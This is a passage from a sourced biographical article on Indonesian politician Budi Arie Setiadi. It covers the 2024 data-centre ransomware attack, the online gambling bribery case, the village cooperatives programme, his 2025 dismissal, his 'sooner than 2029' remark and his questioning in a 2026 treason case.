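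According to The Star's *Indonesian ministry apologises for cyber attack amid calls for resignation* (2024), Budi Arie apologised on 22 June and again on 1 July but did not resign. He declined to comment on the petition except to say that it was "the public's right to have a say". When Reuters asked about the calls to resign, he sent it a different petition, which called for him to stay.

The data recovery did not help his case. On 26 June a Telkom director said that the encrypted data could not be recovered. The ministry aimed to restore the databases of at least 18 institutions by the end of the month but restored five, according to The Record's *Indonesia's communications minister faces pressure to resign following cyberattack*. In early July, the hackers' decryption key became available without a ransom. The ministry, which had earlier reported saving only 2 percent of the data, said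 that the key worked and began using it for a full recovery (Data Center Knowledge's *Indonesia’s Biggest Cyber-Attack Prompts Data Center Audit*).

Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, the ministry's director general of informatics applications, announced his resignation on 4 July. He took responsibility for the failure to protect the centre, citing a "moral failing" (The Jakarta Post's *Top communications ministry official resigns following ransomware attack* (2024)). Jokowi had ordered an audit of the data centres but kept Budi Arie as minister. Asked about calls for Budi Arie to step down, the president answered "Semuanya sudah dievaluasi", according to Antara's *Jokowi jawab desakan agar Menkominfo mundur*. This means "everything has been evaluated", which sounds final, but Bloomberg translated it as "everything was being evaluated", which left the matter open. The petition had 22,177 signatures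 that day and soon passed 23,000. In August a plaintiff sued Budi Arie for failing to prevent the attack or limit its effects (The Jakarta Post's *Communications minister sued over ransomware attack* (2024)). He remained minister until Jokowi's term ended that October.

### The prosecution of ministry staff

The campaign against online gambling caused him more lasting trouble than the data centre. By the end of 2024, Jakarta police had arrested 17 people on suspicion of protecting gambling sites from the ministry's blocking. Ten of them were ministry employees, according to Kompas. Police said the group worked from an office in South Bekasi, outside Jakarta, and had shielded thousands of sites.

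The alleged scheme depended on the ministry's power to block sites, and the more it blocked, the more an operator would gain by paying to stay online. The thousands of sites allegedly protected were few compared with the 3.8 million blocked items, but the operators who could afford protection may well have been among the bigger ones. The total that Budi Arie publicised could therefore keep rising while some of the most profitable sites stayed open.

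On 14 May 2025 prosecutors opened their case against four defendants at the South Jakarta District Court. The indictment also concerned Budi Arie, who was by then minister of cooperatives. Ristiyanti (2025), in *Budi Arie alleged to get 50% share of online gambling bribery*, reports that prosecutors alleged half of the bribes were his share. Indra (2025), in *Minister Budi Arie in hot water over online gambling indictment*, reports that he was alleged to have accepted half the money. These are different allegations, because people who collect bribes can set aside a share in a minister's name, or tell others that they have, without the minister ever receiving it. Budi Arie has denied taking any of the money.

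In July 2025 prosecutors sought 12 years in prison for Darmawati, who was charged with laundering money from the scheme (VOI's *Darmawati Defendant Of Online Judi Komdigi Sued 12 Years In Prison*). On 27 August the court imposed a sentence of four years and a fine of Rp250 million (VOI's *Defendant Online Judi Komdigi Darmawati Sentenced To 4 Years In Prison*). *Pelaksanaan Penegakan Hukum pada Kasus Situs Judi Online oleh Pegawai Negara*, a law thesis by Herlingga (2026), examines a case against state employees that the same court decided.

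Budi Arie was not one of the four defendants in the May trial, where prosecutors made an allegation about him. Darmawati's conviction did not settle whether that allegation was true. The police questioning in November 2026 was about the alleged treason, not the gambling sites.

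## Minister of Cooperatives, dismissal and the period since

On 21 October 2024, the day after Jokowi's presidency ended, Budi Arie became a minister again when Prabowo swore him in as minister of cooperatives. Prabowo had called him on 15 October to his house in South Jakarta, where Budi Arie had announced Projo's support for him on 14 October 2023. After the 2024 meeting, Budi Arie said that Prabowo wanted his help in improving people's welfare, but did not name a post. On 18 October, according to ANTARA, he met Teten Masduki, the outgoing minister for cooperatives and small businesses, to discuss the transition.

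The ministry was new and fairly small. Teten had run a single ministry for cooperatives and small businesses, which Prabowo split in two. Presiden Republik Indonesia's *Perpres No 139 Tahun 2024* (2024), the presidential regulation that set out the new cabinet, lists the two as numbers 43 and 44 of 48 ministries. Jokowi had 34, so Prabowo had more posts to share among the people who had helped him win.

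A cooperative is a business that its members own and control, usually with one vote each. The ministry's organising regulation, Kementerian Koperasi (2024), defines its field as government affairs concerning cooperatives. Budi Arie said his task was to improve how cooperatives across the country were governed and to train their managers. The post looked like a demotion from his previous ministry, which could block websites and paid for mobile towers. But five months later, Prabowo made village cooperatives a national programme.

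### The Red and White Village Cooperatives

At the end of March 2025 Prabowo issued Presidential Instruction No. 9 of 2025, which ordered ministries and local governments to speed up the creation of 80,000 Red and White Village Cooperatives (*Koperasi Desa Merah Putih*), roughly one for every village and urban ward. Red and white are the colours of the Indonesian flag. The Presidential Advisory Council's (Wantimpres) *President Prabowo Subianto Issued Presidential Instruction of the Republic of Indonesia* presents the programme as a route to self-sufficiency in food and a more equal economy.

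According to Antara's *Prabowo terbitkan inpres pembentukan 80000 koperasi di setiap desa*, each cooperative was to provide cheap staple foods, savings and loans, a clinic, a pharmacy and cold storage for crops and fish. The government hoped that villagers would depend less on middlemen and predatory lenders.

Budi Arie's ministry shared the work with many others. The instruction gave the ministry seven mandates, according to Antara's *Relevansi peran koperasi*. But Prabowo asked Zulkifli Hasan, the coordinating minister for food, to coordinate the programme, and Zulkifli planned a task force to handle it day to day (Antara's *Zulhas sebut siap bentuk satgas harian untuk percepatan koperasi desa*). The agriculture and villages ministries also took part. Budi Arie had been deputy minister of villages for almost four years, so he knew the kind of local government the programme depended on.

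He set the end of June 2025 as the deadline for all 80,000 village cooperatives. In Antara's *Menkop targetkan 80 ribu koperasi desa selesai akhir Juni 2025*, he says that the finance ministry and the ministry of state-owned enterprises would manage savings and loans. He added that banks might help with training and oversee the finances, but that this was not for him to discuss. He had similarly left the question of mobile tower prices to law enforcement. This time the responsibilities really were divided, but how many cooperatives lasted would depend on whether they could repay their loans.

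The ministry met the deadline two weeks early. *Reach Target! 80,002 Red And White Kopdes Has Been Formed* (VOI, 2025) reports that it counted 80,002 cooperatives on 16 June. Budi Arie credited joint work by ministries and local governments, and said the result answered public doubts about the programme. On 21 July, in a village in Klaten, Central Java, Prabowo launched what the health ministry (Kementerian Kesehatan, 2025) describes as the *kelembagaan* (institutional form) of 80,081 cooperatives.

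The count of 80,081 was of organisations rather than working businesses. Between the instruction and 16 June, officials and villagers founded about a thousand cooperatives a day. At that speed a village can hold a meeting, choose officers and complete the paperwork, but it can't also find premises, stock and a competent manager. At the launch the government picked 103 cooperatives as pilot models, or about one in every 780, according to Universitas Gadjah Mada's *UGM Economist Merah Putih Cooperatives Must Uphold Principles to Boost Rural Economy*. The smaller figure is a better guide to how many were ready for business that July, though a few older cooperatives elsewhere may also have been trading.

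The university's economist, Amirullah Setya Hardi, argued that the programme had to respect cooperative principles if it was to help the rural economy. Cooperatives are normally started by people who have a shared need and put in their own money, but under this programme the president first chose how many to create and the villages then had to supply the members. The approach has some merit because poor villages may lack the capital and contacts to start a cooperative unaided, but it makes the number founded a weak measure of demand.

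In October 2025, a month after Budi Arie left, the government was still preparing to build the programme's warehouses and shops. Narasi (2025) reports that officials were completing another presidential instruction, this one to speed up construction by the state company Agrinas and the armed forces. Officials first had to list the village land where the buildings would go. Budi Arie had delivered the part of the programme that his ministry could do quickly, leaving his successor to deliver most of what villagers would use.

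### Dismissal in September 2025

Prabowo dismissed Budi Arie on 8 September 2025, ten and a half months after appointing him minister of cooperatives. He dismissed four other ministers the same day, including the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati. Protests had spread from Jakarta across the country in late August and turned violent, and the president was under pressure to make changes.

Prasetyo Hadi, the state secretary, said the president had acted after weighing various considerations and continually evaluating his cabinet. This official explanation was general enough to apply to any of the five.

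The online gambling case is an obvious possible reason for dismissing Budi Arie in particular. The court had sentenced Darmawati only 12 days before the reshuffle. But prosecutors had not charged Budi Arie, who denies taking money, and Prabowo had kept him for almost four months after the indictment became public, so the case alone does not explain the timing. The protests explain the timing better, but they do not explain why he was one of the five ministers removed.

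Poor results are a less likely reason for Budi Arie's dismissal. He had met the target Prabowo set, whatever the state of the shops and warehouses, and Prabowo had celebrated it in Klaten seven weeks earlier.

Budi Arie's successor, Ferry Juliantono, had been his deputy at the ministry and was a politician from Gerindra, Prabowo's party. Promoting him kept an experienced official in charge of the programme, but it also moved one of the president's favourite projects from the leader of Jokowi's volunteers to a member of Gerindra. Prabowo may have wanted a party colleague in charge once the programme began to spend large sums, and the gambling case may have made Budi Arie easier to dismiss. This is an inference from the timing and the choice of successor; the palace did not give this reason.

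### Projo's third congress and the approach to Gerindra

Budi Arie still led Projo, which opened its third congress at a Jakarta hotel on 1 November 2025, eight weeks after his dismissal. Jokowi had been expected but did not come. In a video he thanked the volunteers for their dedication and asked them to keep working together, according to investortrust.id's *Jokowi Batal Hadiri Pembukaan Kongres Projo* (2025). Budi Arie apologised to the delegates and said that Jokowi's doctors had told him to avoid crowds.

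He then told the congress that Projo had to change. It had finished its task of supporting Jokowi's government for two terms, he said, so it should now support Prabowo's. He had used almost the same words in October 2019, but then he declared Projo's duty to Jokowi over because Prabowo had joined the cabinet.

Two of his announcements drew the most attention. Projo would replace its logo, a silhouette of Jokowi, to look "less like an individual cult", and Budi Arie intended to join Gerindra, as Suhenda (2025) reports in *ProJo's Budi Arie says he intends to join Gerindra*. He asked his friends in Projo to understand if he joined a party one day and told them there was no need to ask which. He also said he might be the only person the president had publicly invited to join. Sufmi Dasco Ahmad, a senior Gerindra politician and deputy speaker of parliament, had said earlier that day that the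 party was ready to welcome anyone.

Budi Arie called Projo one of the earliest supporters of Prabowo's 2024 campaign, but the group formally endorsed Prabowo only four months before the vote.

Budi Arie had good reasons to want to join a political party. Jokowi had left office and Budi Arie had lost his cabinet post, so Projo could offer its members less than at any time since 2014. Joining the president's party would have given him a new route to office.

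Many people took the speech as a farewell to Jokowi, but Budi Arie denied that he or Projo had broken with him. Later events support the denial as far as personal relations go. In August 2026 the two men attended the same political meeting and were close enough to whisper. Still, removing Jokowi's silhouette from the logo of a group founded to make him president is also a political decision. Budi Arie seems to have wanted to keep Jokowi as a friend while offering his organisation to Prabowo.

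Dasco welcomed Budi Arie, but some Gerindra members objected to taking him in. Dasco attributed their objections to normal political dynamics. The objections are understandable, since a former minister with his own national organisation would compete with them for posts and candidacies.

Gerindra does not appear to have admitted him. In August and November 2026, the Indonesian press still identified him as the chair of Projo and a former minister, not as a Gerindra politician. By then his relations with Prabowo's supporters had become much worse.

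### "Sooner than 2029"

In August 2026 a video circulated of Budi Arie speaking at a meeting in Jakarta that Jokowi also attended. Budi Arie told the audience he had just whispered to Jokowi that his instinct was that the next presidential election, due in 2029, would come "sooner than 2029". *Budi Arie Muncul usai Viral Ucapan Percepatan Pemilu Sebelum 2029* (Anugrahadi, 2026) quotes the speech at length.

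He based the idea on the demonstrations at the time and on public anxiety about the economy. He said his experience of history led him to believe that something in society was abnormal, and he spoke of a *patahan sejarah* (a fracture in history). "If there is an acceleration, what then? Are we ready?" he asked. He also said that "we" did not necessarily want an acceleration, and that he was only trying to get his friends to think beyond 2029.

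His example made the remark more provocative. He asked why the election after 1997 had come in 1999. As the founder of *Bergerak!*, he knew well that the reason was the fall of Suharto, the standard Indonesian example of a government ending early. Budi Arie was using it to discuss the prospects of a president less than two years into his term.

The remark sounded worse because, under Indonesia's constitution, the vice-president serves out the term if a president leaves office early, and the vice-president was Jokowi's son Gibran. A listener could take this as Jokowi's best-known volunteer leader, with Jokowi in the room, imagining events that would make Jokowi's son president. Although Budi Arie spoke of an early election, not of Gibran taking over, and nothing he said amounted to a plan, the remark was careless in that company.

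Projo tried to limit the damage on 25 August by describing the remark as Budi Arie's personal view (Republika, *Projo Klarifikasi Pernyataan Viral Budi Arie tentang 'Percepatan Politik', Begini Penjelasannya*, 2026). The Indonesian Solidarity Party (PSI), which is close to Jokowi, announced that he was neither a member nor an official of the party and asked people to stop connecting PSI with what he said (Wisesa, *PSI: Budi Arie Bukan Kader, Berhenti Seret Nama PSI*, 2026). The party also criticised talk of changing the government mid-term as contrary to its principles, according to *PSI Kritik Ucapan Budi Arie Soal Percepatan Pemilu* (Sunaryo, 2026), whose headline calls it the thinking of people with too little to do.

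On 26 August Budi Arie apologised on Instagram to anyone the remark had displeased (Khabibi, 2026, *Budi Arie Minta Maaf Soal Pernyataan "Percepatan Sejarah"*). He said that the analysis was his own and had no connection with Jokowi, and that he would accept the consequences. He did not withdraw the prediction, and he blamed part of the trouble on misinterpretation. His denial of any connection with Jokowi was a little awkward, because he had told the audience that he had shared the thought with him. Jokowi could have heard it without agreeing.

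The apology did not satisfy Gerakan Cinta Prabowo ("Love Prabowo Movement"), one of the president's own volunteer groups. On 2 September its chairman, H. Kurniawan, went to Bareskrim, the national police's criminal investigation agency, to report Budi Arie. *Relawan Prabowo Laporkan Budi Arie ke Bareskrim, Buntut Pernyataan Pemilu 2029* (Batubara, 2026) quotes Kurniawan as saying the remark had hurt Prabowo's supporters while they were busy with forest fires and other disasters. He also said it showed people were preparing to replace the president before 2029.

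That second charge goes further than the speech. Budi Arie asked whether his audience would be ready for an early change, which is different from saying that anyone was arranging it. It is also unclear how far the police took the matter. Kurniawan said he would file a formal police report, while *Buntut Pernyataan Percepatan Pemilu, Budi Arie Diadukan ke Bareskrim* (Simbolon, 2026) uses the word for lodging a complaint, which can be a lesser step.

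### A witness in the treason case

Twelve weeks later Budi Arie was himself at Bareskrim in connection with a much larger case. On 23 November 2026 the agency named Listyo Sigit Prabowo, the former national police chief, and five other high-ranking officers as suspects in an alleged plot to commit treason, an offence with a maximum penalty of death. The investigation began with claims that the president and other public figures had been illegally wiretapped. Investigators accuse the six of conspiring to weaken public trust in President Prabowo's government so that Listyo could keep his post.

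Police did not immediately present evidence for the treason allegation, according to ABC News' *Indonesia names 6 current and former police officials as suspects* (2026). Listyo, who is not related to the president, wrote in a letter from detention, "I am not a traitor, and I will never be a traitor." His lawyer said the letter was authentic. The police had already discharged him after an ethics commission found that he had abused his authority, and he wrote that he would not appeal that decision. The Straits Times' *Indonesia’s former police chief says he is not a traitor* (2026) reports that many people had long regarded Listyo as an ally of Jokowi, and that the case had fed speculation about tension between Jokowi and Prabowo.

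Bareskrim questioned Budi Arie for ten hours on Friday 27 November as a witness, not a suspect. Investigators had questioned 71 people by the day they named the six suspects, according to Xinhua's *Indonesia names former police chief among 6 suspects in alleged plot* (2026).

Budi Arie told reporters afterwards that a good citizen had a duty to help the investigation. He said the only suspect he knew was Listyo, his colleague in Jokowi's cabinet and then in Prabowo's. He also said he had not been in touch with Listyo for almost a year, since leaving the government (Yunizar (2026), in *Budi Arie Hanya Kenal Jenderal Listyo Sigit di Kasus Dugaan Makar*). He had been out of the cabinet for more than 14 months by then, so the figure was probably approximate.

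The police did not explain in detail what they wanted from him. They had also summoned Devid Agus Yunanto, once Jokowi's personal assistant, for the same day. Early reports said both men had attended, but Devid did not appear, and the police rescheduled his appearance for the following Monday. Because both men were from Jokowi's circle, reporters asked about the former president, and Budi Arie said investigators had not raised any link between Jokowi and the alleged plot, according to Batubara (2026) in *Budi Arie Diperiksa Bareskrim Terkait Makar, Ditanya soal Jokowi?*.

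He also said that his viral video had nothing to do with the treason case. The subjects overlap, since investigators have linked some of the suspects to anti-government demonstrations and he had cited demonstrations as a sign of early change. But commenting on protests is not evidence of organising them, and many Indonesians were discussing them that year.

On 3 December a Bareskrim director, Susatyo Purnomo Condro, said there would probably be new suspects. *Tak Berhenti di Listyo Sigit Cs, Bareskrim Ungkap Bakal Ada Tersangka Baru* (Yunizar, 2026) still listed the same six officers as suspects and did not include Budi Arie. Three days later the new police chief, Suyudi Ario Seto, said investigators were still looking into other perpetrators (Batubara (2026), in *Kapolri Bidik Pihak Lain di Kasus Dugaan Makar Listyo Sigit Cs*). As of 6 December 2026, no change in Budi Arie's status as a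 witness had been reported.
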